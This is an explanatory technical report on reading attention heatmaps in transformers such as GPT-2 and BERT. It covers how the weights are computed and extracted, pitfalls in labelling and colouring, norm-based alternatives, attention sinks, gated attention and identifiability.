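# Reading attention heatmaps in transformers: which layers and heads to inspect, and why one layer can mislead

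## What an attention map is and what people read into it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. As it processes a text, a transformer computes many tables called attention maps. Each number in a table is the share of the total weight, between 0 and 1, that one component of the network gives to one place in the text when it updates another place. Colouring the cells by value turns the table into a heatmap. People often read the heatmap as a picture of which words the model relied on, but how far that reading holds depends on what the numbers represent.

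### From text to a prediction

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words, or special markers that it handles as single units. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an interactive guide that runs the language model GPT-2 in a web browser, uses the example "Data visualization empowers", which becomes four tokens because "empowers" splits into "em" and "powers". For each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps one vector, a long list of numbers. That vector starts as the token's embedding, which is learned for that token, combined with information about its position.

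The model's layers then update these vectors one after another. Each layer has an attention part and a small feed-forward network, and both compute something from the current vectors and add the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at a position the residual stream. It is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Whatever layer 2 added is still there when the vector reaches layer 11, unless a layer in between cancelled it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

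The feed-forward network works on each position separately, so content can pass from one position to another only through attention. This is a good reason to look at attention when asking which words affected which. Each layer's attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head reads the residual stream and adds its own result to it, so no head uses the output of another head in the same layer. A head's name gives its layer and then its number, both counted from 0, so 11.10 is head 10 in layer 11.

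After the last layer, a model such as GPT-2 multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix called the unembedding. This produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out that because each layer adds its output to the vector, the logits split into a sum if the rescaling steps between layers are treated as fixed. The sum has one term for each head in each layer, including the early layers, one for each feed-forward network and one for the embedding.

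### One head, one row

For each position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream, using three learned matrices. The query belongs to the position being updated and determines which other positions will match it. The key belongs to a position being read, and the match between a query and a key is their dot product, a single number. The value also belongs to the position being read, and it is the content that the head passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, the attention map A and the head's output are:

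A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

head output = A·V

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key vector. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because dot products tend to be large when d is large, and with large scores in the softmax, training barely changes the weights. Softmax raises e to the power of each score in a row and divides each result by the row's total.

This example uses invented numbers, with d = 4 and the three tokens "The", "cat" and "sat". The head is updating the position of "sat", and the dot products of that position's query with the three keys are 2, 6 and 4. Dividing by √4 gives 1, 3 and 2. The exponentials are 2.72, 20.09 and 7.39, which add up to 30.19. Dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, which sum to 1. If the values at the three positions are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10), the weighted sum is about (3.3, 9.1). The last row of the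 table shows these weights, and the other two rows come from the same procedure with other scores.

| Position being updated | The | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | | |
| cat | 0.27 | 0.73 | |
| sat | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Rows are queries and columns are keys. Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so a bright cell means that a position matched better than the others in its row, even if they all matched badly. Softmax also makes each row sum to 1, so a head must distribute all its weight even when no position is useful. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) found that in GPT-2 small, an average of 57% of attention goes to the first token.

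One step remains before the result reaches the residual stream. The head multiplies its weighted sum by an output matrix, which turns it back into a vector of the stream's length. What a head actually adds from one position to another, its contribution, is then:

contribution = attention weight × (vector at the position being read × value matrix × output matrix)

Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's attention weights are separable from its value and output matrices. The weights determine where the head reads from, and the matrices determine what it takes from there and how it writes it. An attention map shows only the weights.

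### The empty triangle, and models without one

The blank cells in the table come from the causal mask. GPT-2 learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, and training would be pointless if a position could read the token it has to predict. Vaswani and colleagues mask later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly 0. This leaves the upper right triangle of a heatmap empty. The first position can only read itself, so its weight is always 1. Rows further down split the same total among more cells, so a weight of 0.2 is unremarkable in the fifth row but very large in the three-hundredth.

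Models with this mask, such as the GPT family, are called decoders. Encoders have no mask, so each position can read every other and the whole square fills up. The best-known encoder, BERT, learned by filling in hidden words from the context on both sides. Its input starts with a special marker, [CLS], that stands for no word. When people adapt BERT to sort texts into classes, they feed the final vector at the [CLS] position to the classifier, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. According to *MaxPoolBERT* (2025), that vector has to "carry all the necessary information from the entire input sequence". This would not work in a decoder, because the mask would let a marker at the front read only itself.

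In a GPT, people usually care about the bottom row, which is for the last position, where the model predicts the next token. In a BERT classifier, they care about the row for [CLS].

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention maps for a single sentence, as does BERT base. For a sentence of 20 tokens, each GPT-2 map has 210 filled cells, which makes 30,240 weights in total. Cho and colleagues display one layer and one head at a time to avoid overwhelming learners. Vig and Belinkov built a view that shows every head as a thumbnail, but their printed figure omits half the layers and half the heads, leaving 36 of the 144 maps. Readers have to choose which maps to examine, and they commonly choose the final layer, meaning the last layer that contains attention.

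### The common reading and what it assumes

People were reading attention as an explanation before the transformer existed. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, added attention to an earlier type of translation model and plotted the weights in greyscale, with the English source words along one side and the French output words along the other. For the phrase "European Economic Area", the bright cells linked "zone" to "Area" first and then moved back one English word at a time, following French word order. Bahdanau et al. read each row as showing which source positions the model "considered more important" for that output word.

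In that model, there were good reasons to read the map this way. There was only one map, its rows were output words, and the weighted sum went directly into the calculation of the next word. Even so, the vector at each source position already held information about the whole sentence, especially the nearby words, so the label "Area" was only roughly right. A transformer's attention can be plotted the same way, but there are dozens or hundreds of maps, and most of them feed further layers instead of an output. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and printed some striking examples. These came from "layer 5 of 6", which is the second-to-last layer if the count starts at 1.

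Later users mostly looked at the final layers. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, reviewed studies published between 2020 and early 2024 that try to explain attention-based models, mainly those that combine several kinds of input. They describe looking at only the final layer as one of the most common attention-based methods, and attribute this to the belief that final layers hold the abstract features that best link input to output. One of their examples is a system for detecting depression from patients' health records, whose developers showed the last layer's attention without specifying how they combined its heads. Several other teams averaged the heads.

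Recent papers still use final-layer attention to judge which words matter. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the [CLS] row of the final layer as the "most straightforward" way to score the words of a news sentence. Each word's importance is the weight in its cell. They note that this score ignores how earlier layers route information, and they test it against two alternatives. *Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a separate network to predict which tokens matter, and takes all of that network's attention features from BERT's final layer.

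People commonly read the final layer's heatmap as showing which words the model used. That is a causal claim, and the usual test for it is ablation, which means removing part of the model's computation, or replacing it with something neutral such as an average, to see how the output changes. A heatmap involves no such test. It shows a pattern that a person may or may not find sensible. Chen and colleagues distinguish plausibility (whether the highlighted words match those a human expert would pick) from faithfulness (whether the model relied on them), and a map can do well on plausibility but badly on faithfulness.

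People seldom explain why a bright cell should mean that the model "used" a token. Kadem and Zheng (2026) write in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that the idea that strongly attended tokens must matter for the decision was "rarely stated explicitly" in early work, and *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) calls it an "intuitive assumption". It is several assumptions, and the formula for a contribution helps to separate them, because anyone who reads a heatmap this way must make assumptions about everything in the formula that the heatmap leaves out.

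1. *The labels name what is stored at each position.* The column headed "cat" shows how much the head read from a certain vector. To conclude that the model used the word "cat", one has to suppose that this vector still stands for "cat" after eleven layers of additions. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, identify this as an implicit premise of studies that, for instance, see a head linking "Labradoodle" to "dog" and infer that it has captured the relation between a breed and its species.

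2. *The weight measures the amount moved.* The weight multiplies a transformed vector, and that vector may be long or short. Reading brightness as quantity amounts to assuming that the transformed vectors all have about the same length.

3. *The final layer is where the information arrives.* No content can move between positions after the last attention layer, so anything the last position needs from elsewhere must have reached it by then. The common reading assumes something stronger, namely that the content stays at its own word's position until the final layer fetches it.

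4. *High attention favours the answer.* A contribution is a vector, and the unembedding can turn it into a higher score for the model's answer or a lower one. Attention weights are never negative, so the map looks the same in both cases.

5. *One map, or the average of several, stands for the rest.* The final layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, each with its own map and its own value and output matrices, and 132 more heads sit in the layers below. Averaging the final layer's heads gives a single tidy picture, but it treats a weight of 0.6 in one head as equivalent to a weight of 0.6 in another. *Learning to Explain* avoids the averaging by keeping the 12 heads separate and recording, for each token, both the weight that [CLS] gives it and the weight it gives [CLS], 24 numbers in all.

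## How a heatmap is produced and labelled

BertViz, which Jesse Vig introduced in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), is a free tool for drawing attention maps. Its manual, PyPI's *BertViz* page, gives a short example using the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". The code loads a model and its tokenizer, converts the sentence into token numbers, runs the model once and keeps the attention weights. It then converts the token numbers back into text for the labels and passes the labels and weights to a drawing function.

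Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, part of the documentation for the widely used Transformers library, describes the attention weights as one array per layer, with dimensions for the text, the head, the row and the column. For a single text, the stacked arrays have the shape layers × heads × rows × columns. For GPT-2 small and a 20-token sentence, this is 12 × 12 × 20 × 20, or 57,600 numbers, a little under half of which are zeros produced by the causal mask. To get head 11.10, a user takes `attentions[11][0, 10]` (layer 11, first text, head 10), which gives a 20 × 20 table that any plotting library can colour.

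### Why the weights are often missing

With current software, the same steps may return no weights, because fast attention code never builds the full table. In the invented row for "sat", the exponentials were 2.72, 20.09 and 7.39. Fast code goes through the keys in blocks and keeps two running totals, one of the exponentials and one of the exponentials multiplied by their value vectors. The final totals are 30.2 and (101, 275), and dividing the second by the first gives (3.3, 9.1), the same weighted sum as before. The code discards each block's exponentials as it goes, so the weight of 0.67 for "cat" is never in memory.

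This saves a great deal of memory on long texts, since doubling the length of a text quadruples the size of the table. PyTorch's *out of the box acceleration* reports that the memory needed for N tokens is on the order of N² for the traditional method and N for a memory-efficient one. GPT-2 small can read at most 1,024 tokens. At that length, its 144 tables hold about 151 million numbers, which take up about 600 megabytes at four bytes each. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and a text of 10,000 tokens, keeping every table would take about 200 gigabytes, even at two bytes per number.

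Version 5.12 of the Transformers library computes attention by default with a fast PyTorch routine called SDPA, according to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*. If a user requests the attention weights from SDPA, the library logs a warning and returns none. To get them, a user needs to set `attn_implementation="eager"`, which selects the plain method, and `output_attentions=True`, which returns the weights. Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes eager as "a simple matrix multiplication without any optimization on top". BertViz's sample code includes only the second setting, so users of a recent version may have to add the first. The eager method is likely to stay available because, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5*, it remains in each model's own file while the fast versions move to a shared interface. Apart from rounding, all the methods perform the same computation,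 so an eager map is also valid for a model that normally runs on fast code.

Hugging Face warns that if someone writes their own attention function without also registering a matching mask function, the library creates no mask, and positions in a decoder can then attend to later positions. When this happens, the upper right triangle of the heatmap fills up, so checking that it is empty can catch the problem.

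### Tokens, words and markers

BERT's tokenizer turns "The cat sat on the mat" into eight tokens, adding [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end. Labelling the rows with only the six words puts "The" on the [CLS] row and each later word one row too early. Converting the token IDs back into text, as BertViz does, avoids this error.

Words that the tokenizer splits are harder to label. A heatmap can show the pieces separately, which is accurate but awkward to read, or merge them into words. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, merged them by adding up the columns of a word's pieces and averaging its rows. Here are invented weights for the two pieces of "empowers" in "Data visualization empowers":

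| Position being updated | Data | visualization | em | powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| em | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| powers | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Adding the last two columns gives "empowers" 0.20 in the first row and 0.50 in the second. Averaging the two rows then gives 0.35 for "Data", 0.30 for "visualization" and 0.35 for "empowers", which still sum to 1. Averaging the columns as well would halve a word's weight just because the tokenizer had split it in two. But adding columns makes a head that spreads its weight evenly over all tokens seem to favour long, rare words, because those have more pieces. Merging also hides the 0.30 weight from "powers" to "em". This transfer between two positions now looks like a word attending to itself.

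Markers such as [CLS] often receive a lot of attention weight. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that lets users hide BERT's markers or GPT-2's first token, then rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. If a row gives 0.95 to the first token and 0.02 to "cat", hiding the first token raises "cat" to 0.40.

### Axes and numbering

In this report's tables the rows are queries and the columns are keys, but other plots may swap them. Misreading the axes turns "sat attends to cat" into "cat attends to sat". In a decoder, swapped axes are easy to spot because the empty triangle moves from the upper right to the lower left. An encoder has no empty triangle, so the only reliable check is to add up the weights along each axis. The weights for each query sum to 1, while those for each key generally do not. Some plotting functions also put the first row at the bottom,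 which flips the picture vertically but does not swap the axes.

Numbering can cause mistakes that are harder to notice. BertViz counts layers and heads from 0, while Kobayashi and colleagues count from 1, so their layer 2 is layer 1 in BertViz. In a 12-layer model, a mention of "layer 0" shows that the count starts at 0, and "layer 12" shows that it starts at 1, but any number in between is ambiguous. People who use the Transformers library to compare attention maps with the vectors at each position can also mismatch the two, because the list of vectors starts with the embeddings, before any layer has run. Entry 5 in the list of attention maps therefore belongs to the layer that reads entry 5 in the list of vectors and produces entry 6.

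Some models also have several stacks of layers, each with its own layer 3. For a translation model, BertViz offers separate sets of maps for attention within the encoder, within the decoder, and from the decoder to the encoder. *VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021) studies a model that answers questions about images, with separate layers for words, for objects in the image, and for exchanges between the two. It includes the layer type in each head's name, so "lang_3_1" is a head that relates words only to other words.

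### Colour

If the colour scale is fixed from 0 to 1, a given shade means the same weight in every map, but maps of long texts look almost blank. When a row's weight is spread evenly over 300 tokens, each gets only about 0.003. Stretching the scale so that the darkest shade marks the largest weight in the map makes faint patterns visible, but a map whose largest weight is 0.08 then looks as vivid as one whose largest is 0.9. Kobayashi and colleagues stretch the scale separately for each of their alignment heatmaps, and Vig and Belinkov use different scales for different parts of speech. They mention this in the text or caption, but a reader who only glances at the figures will miss it.

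In a decoder, setting the top of the colour scale to the largest weight has no effect on a complete map, because the first position's attention weight on itself is always 1. Cropping the first column may leave a much lower maximum, which makes the remaining cells darker although their weights are unchanged. When comparing several heads, it is safer to use one colour scale for all of them and print its end points next to the maps.

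### The row's label and the next word

Even a correctly labelled row in a decoder's heatmap is easy to misread, because the label is the token the model has just read, and the model uses that position to predict the next one. The row "sat" shows what the model attended to when predicting the token after "sat", perhaps "on". The attention used to predict "sat" itself is in the row above, labelled "cat". The bottom row of a prompt's heatmap shows the attention used to predict a token that does not appear on the map. BERT has no such offset when it fills in a hidden word, because it makes the prediction at that word's own position.

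Kobayashi and colleagues found this offset in a small transformer they trained to translate German into English. The decoder had six layers with four heads each, and the maps they examined show its attention to the German sentence, with English rows and German columns. In one example, the decoder has just read "a" and is about to produce "student". Earlier layers attend mainly to "ein", the German for "a", and later layers to "Schüler", the German for "student". Both patterns are in the row for the same position, so the label that suits the row changes from "a" in the earlier layers to "student" in the later ones.

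To measure this over many sentences, they compared the maps with a reference set of matching German and English words. They fed the decoder the correct translation and added up the values from the four heads in each layer. For each row, they took the German word with the largest value and paired it with either the English word just read (the input) or the one to be predicted next (the output). The alignment error rate is 0 when the pairs match the reference perfectly and 100 when none do. They did this with attention weights and again with the lengths of the contributions. The table gives averages over five training runs, with layers counted from 1.

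| Row paired with | Value used | Best layer | Error rate in best layer | Mean error rate over all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output word | attention weight | 4 or 5 | 47.7 | 68.4 |
| Output word | length of contribution | 5 | 41.4 | 62.9 |
| Input word | attention weight | 2 | 29.8 | 68.5 |
| Input word | length of contribution | 2 | 25.0 | 60.4 |

For comparison, two standard word-alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, scored 28.4 and 21.0. The best transformer layer was not the final one, even for output words. Earlier studies had found that alignments in transformer attention were noisy, and these results suggest that the choice of layer and label was part of the reason.

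Changing only the row labels of a heatmap has the clearest effect in the layer with the largest average contributions. That layer's error rate was 25.0 when its rows were paired with input words and 83.0 when the same rows were paired with output words.

Kobayashi and colleagues point out a second cause of the gap between 29.8 and 47.7. The input words are always correct because the experimenters supply them, but the model may have been about to produce a different output word from the one in the reference. The result for input words was less stable in a version with eight heads per layer, where the best layer's weights scored 38.7 for input words, with a standard deviation of 8.9 across training runs, and 49.3 for output words.

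These scores also depend on how markers are treated. An English word was counted as having no German partner when its largest value fell on the end-of-sentence marker. That marker often received large weights but contributed little, which helps explain why the lengths of contributions gave better alignments than the weights did. All of these scores measure plausibility, not whether the model needed "Schüler" to produce "student".

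### Matrix, lines or grid

The coloured matrix is the most complete display because every weight has its own cell, but it doesn't work for long texts. A map of 1,000 tokens has a million cells, and on a plot 800 pixels wide the software has to merge or drop columns, so a thin bright line can disappear. The labels become illegible at much shorter text lengths.

BertViz's head view writes the tokens in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Stronger weights get heavier lines, and each head has its own colour. Yeh and colleagues chose this form over the heatmap because they judged it more readable for longer sentences, but it is readable partly because they omit some connections. The lines their tool draws across its plots of a single head show only each token's two largest weights, so a head that divides its attention between two tokens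 can look like one that spreads it over fifty. For images, they found that drawing every connection was often unreadable, and one of their views draws only those above 0.1. A position that attends evenly to ten or more patches therefore gets no lines.

Neither of these displays helps a reader decide which head to open. BertViz's model view shows all the heads as thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. This makes it easy to spot patterns, such as a head that always attends to the previous token, but the tokens are visible only after a click, and one strong weight in a long text may be smaller than a pixel. According to its manual, BertViz is meant for short inputs. The manual recommends loading fewer layers when the tool gets slow, but then the user has to choose which layers to load. Jaunet and colleagues compress the overview further by colouring each head according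 to how narrowly or broadly it attends, and the user opens the full heatmap from there. However, two heads that focus equally narrowly on entirely different words get the same colour.

AttentionViz has a similar-looking grid, but each panel is a scatterplot of one head's query and key vectors from about 200 sentences, arranged so that a query tends to lie near the keys it matches. The plots show patterns that a single sentence cannot reveal, such as spirals in BERT heads that attend to the next token. But distance is only a proxy for attention. The average correlation between distance and the query-key dot product was −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2 (−1 would be a perfect match). A query can also lie close to a key from another sentence, which it cannot attend to.

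### A specimen caption

A caption has to supply whatever the reader cannot recover from the picture. This one is for a heatmap of head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, which Vig and Belinkov found to focus on the previous token:

> **Attention weights of head 4.11 in GPT-2 small for "The cat sat on the mat".** Layers and heads are both numbered from 0 to 11. Each row is the position being updated, labelled with its input token; the model uses that position to predict the next token. Each column is a position being read, and every row sums to 1. The tokenizer split the sentence into six whole-word tokens and added no markers. Colour runs from 0 (white) to 1 (dark blue). The map shows every row and column from a single run, without merging, averaging or rescaling. The weights do not measure the size or direction of what the head adds. We picked this head out of 144 as a clear case of attention to the previous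 token, so it is not typical.

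## Attention weight and the amount of information moved

To treat a bright cell as a large contribution is to ignore half of the formula for a contribution. Kobayashi and colleagues write the weight that position i gives to position j as α_ij, and the transformed vector that it multiplies as f(x_j). The head then adds this sum to position i:

y_i = α_i1·f(x_1) + α_i2·f(x_2) + … + α_in·f(x_n)

A heatmap shows only the α's, but the size of each term also depends on the length of f(x_j), which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a comma whose f(x) has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a noun whose f(x) has length 3. The comma's contribution has length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the noun's has length 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The noun's contribution is more than three times as long as the comma's, even though its weight is one ninth of the comma's.

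Norm-based analysis measures the length, or norm, of α·f(x) instead of α alone. The results fit into the same grid as an attention map, although the rows no longer sum to 1. The lengths don't show when two long contributions point in opposite directions and cancel out, or whether a contribution raises or lowers the score of the model's answer.

In BERT base, the length of f(x) in a given head is typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average. Variation of that size leaves weights a fair guide, since a vector with a weight of 0.6 would nearly always contribute more than one with a weight of 0.2. But the extremes are much further apart, and in head 1.3 (layer 2, head 4 in Kobayashi and colleagues' numbering), the longest vector is 13 times as long as the shortest. More importantly, the short vectors tend to occur where the weights are largest.

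### BERT's separator marker

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT base on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Each 128-token passage contained two paragraphs, both followed by a [SEP] marker. Evenly spread attention would give the two markers 1.6% of the weight, but in layers 6 to 10 they received more than half. If weight measured information, those layers would be getting most of their information from markers that don't stand for any word.

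Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. In head 8-10 (their numbering), for example, the direct object of a verb attends to the verb, and picking the most-attended word finds the right verb 86.8% of the time. Words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues also calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would alter BERT's training loss. From layer 5 on, changing the weight on [SEP] made very little difference. They doubted that the [SEP] positions collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because heads put over 90% of their weight on the [SEP] markers when updating a [SEP] position, and so collect almost nothing from the rest of the passage.

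Kobayashi and colleagues reran the analysis on 992 of these sequences and found out how a marker can receive so much of a head's weight and contribute so little to the head's output. They computed the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the vector f(x), which would be −1 if larger weights always went with shorter vectors.

| Token being read | Rank correlation of weight and length |
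|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

For [SEP], large weights and short vectors largely offset each other. The contributions of the markers and punctuation, measured by length, were generally small. This also explains the earlier result about the training loss. In the sum above, a small change in α_ij changes the head's output by that amount times f(x_j), so the change has little effect when f(x_j) is short. The two results support each other but are not fully independent, because both partly reflect the short f(x_j).

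For ordinary words, the weights and lengths are nearly unrelated, so a map of weights doesn't mislead as systematically, but it still misses a difference between common and rare words. Averaged over all heads, f(x) is longer for rarer words (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank), while the weight is almost unrelated to rarity (0.06). If "the" and "photosynthesis" are equally bright in a heatmap, it probably understates the contribution of "photosynthesis".

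### Why so much attention goes to the first token

[SEP] is an attention sink, a position that receives a lot of attention regardless of the text's content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that sinks occur in nearly every kind of transformer. In models like GPT, the sink is usually the first token, which in many models is a beginning-of-text marker.

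Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that "almost 80%" of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to this marker in a typical prompt. The figure comes from a slightly different measurement, the share of heads whose average weight on the marker was above 0.8, which was 78% of the model's 16,128 heads. That guarantees only that the marker gets at least 63% of all the attention, though the true share could well be 80%. These heads, called strong sinks, made up 73% of heads in the 70B model and 46% in the 8B model.

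One explanation for attention sinks is that they limit mixing between positions. Each head adds a weighted average of other positions' vectors, and repeated averaging can make the vectors at different positions too similar to tell apart. This risk grows with the number of layers and the length of the text. A head that puts its weight on a first token with a short value vector adds almost nothing, which keeps the positions distinct.

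Two results fit this account. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on the same amount of text but with different maximum sequence lengths. Sinks were almost absent in the model trained on 128-token sequences and became much more common at longer lengths. They also changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the model when the beginning marker was missing. This result is harder to interpret, because removing the marker can break a model. Removing it from one of their small models, which had been trained with the marker always in first place, raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

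A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B uses the beginning marker as a sink. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the marker. The marker has the shortest value vector in the example and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere. On a heatmap, nearly all the brightness is in the first column, but only the apostrophe's cell corresponds to a large update.

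Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a softmax head can't do this kind of job without a sink. In the proof's task, a head must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Its weights must sum to 1 at every position. If it put some weight on ordinary tokens at a non-trigger position, their transformed vectors would have to be close to zero to keep the output at zero, and the head would then have nothing to average at the trigger. So away from the trigger, nearly all the weight must go to the first token, whose transformed vector can be zero because the task never needs it. With an alternative to softmax that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, a head can solve the same task with no weight on the first token. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only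 in some layer and at some position.

Researchers disagree about whether sinks are needed in practice. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) argue that sinks adjust how much each head adds and steer some heads towards nearby words. They report suppressing sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. Ran-Milo's proof covers one type of task, so both can be right. In all these accounts, the weight on a sink controls how much the head takes from everywhere else, which matters more for reading a heatmap than whether sinks are needed.

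### Some sinks carry content

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that not every sink can safely be ignored, at least in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. Some sinks there do nothing, while others broadcast, adding nearly the same substantial vector to every position. Both kinds appear on the heatmap as a bright vertical stripe.

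To tell them apart, Fesser and colleagues compare the length of the sink's value vector with the average length for the other tokens in the same head. They count a head as having a sink if at least 90% of its rows give the same token a weight of 0.5 or more. They classify the sink as do-nothing if its value vector is at most 0.2 times the average length, and as broadcast if it is at least 0.5 times the average. They leave sinks between those thresholds unclassified. In the vision model DINOv2-G, the do-nothing sinks were mostly in the early and middle layers and the broadcast sinks in the deeper ones.

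They then altered the sinks in trained models and measured the effect on the final layer's patch vectors.

| Change | Do-nothing sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set its value vector to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Swap in a sink's value vector from another image | Little effect | Fairly small effect |
| Swap in an ordinary token's value vector | Large effect | Large effect |
| Block attention to it | Large effect | Large effect |

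In the second row, a sink's vector from another image works almost as well as the original, so the vector can't carry much information about the particular image. In these heads, the broadcast seems closer to a constant that the model always adds. But in a small model that Fesser and colleagues trained on an artificial task, the broadcast vector did carry information specific to the input.

A sink like the one in the last row can contribute nothing and still be necessary, because blocking attention to it forces the weight onto other tokens, whose vectors aren't short. Something similar happens when software discards old tokens to save memory during a long conversation. MIT HAN Lab found that models then produced gibberish, and that keeping only the first four of the old tokens prevented this.

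The thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 come from vision models and may not suit text. They also apply to value vectors before multiplication by the output matrix, which can lengthen or shorten the vectors. For a language model, comparing the lengths of f(x) directly is safer.

### Models with gates or learned sinks

Some newer models have other ways for a head to do nothing, which change the attention map. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's weighted sum by a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the vector at the position being updated. The simplest version uses one factor per head and position, and another uses a separate factor for each entry of the head's output. In their comparison, gating cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and its share in layer 21 from 83% to 4%.

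A gated model's heatmap looks more informative because the bright first column has mostly gone. But the gate acts after the softmax, so each row still sums to 1 even when the gate is almost closed. With one factor per head, the contribution becomes:

contribution = gate × attention weight × f(x)

If f(x) has length 3, a weight of 0.9 with a gate of 0.02 gives a contribution of length 0.054. A weight of 0.2 with a gate of 0.9 gives 0.54, ten times as much. A bright first column hints that a head is inactive in an ordinary model, but in a gated model this information is in the gate, so comparing rows or heads requires plotting the gate values too.

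Gating doesn't necessarily remove every kind of sink. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to a vision transformer, do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. They trained only one model of each type, so the exact numbers might differ if the training were repeated, but the increase is large.

In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, each head instead has a learned number that enters the softmax as if it were the score of one more token (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*). This extra token has no value vector, so any weight it receives adds nothing to the head's output.

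In the invented row for "sat", if the learned sink has a score of 4, its exponential is 54.60 and the row's total rises from 30.19 to 84.79.

| | The | cat | sat | Learned sink | Sum over visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | | 1.00 |
| With a learned sink | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The code in Unsloth's guide to training gpt-oss adds the sink as an extra column, applies the softmax and then drops the column. A heatmap of what remains has rows that sum to less than 1, and by different amounts. These sums are expected. The missing 0.64 shows how much the head's output is reduced at this position, and rescaling the row to sum to 1 would erase that information. Because the rows no longer sum to 1, adding up the weights along each axis doesn't show which axis holds the queries.

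Hugging Face says its default attention routine, SDPA, doesn't support gpt-oss because the sink has to be included before the softmax.

### Different maps with the same output

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that for long texts, many different attention maps would have given exactly the same output.

A head can produce the same output from different attention weights. Suppose its value vectors contain only one number each, and the values at three positions are 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2, and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2. The middle position is the brightest in the first map and the faintest in the second, but this difference can't affect the rest of the model, which receives the same number either way.

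In BERT base, each value vector has 64 entries, so a row of weights over n tokens must satisfy 64 equations to produce a given output and one more to sum to 1. If n is greater than 65, some weights can increase and others decrease without changing the output. The new weights can't be negative, but softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0, so a small enough change is always possible. For a text of 128 tokens, a row can change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the output. Many newer models have larger heads (Qiu and colleagues use 128 entries), but their prompts are often thousands of tokens long.

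Despite the proof, the heatmap correctly shows the one map the model computed from its queries and keys. The proof also doesn't establish that the alternative maps look very different. When a row puts nearly all its weight on one token, the other weights are close to 0 and can hardly be lowered, so the row may have little room to change. The shading deserves the least trust in long texts, in rows that spread their weight over many tokens.

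As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which removes from each row the part that has no effect on the head's output. In the small example, both rows become (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which still gives an output of 2. Effective attention values need not sum to 1, and some can be negative, so they can't be read as shares.

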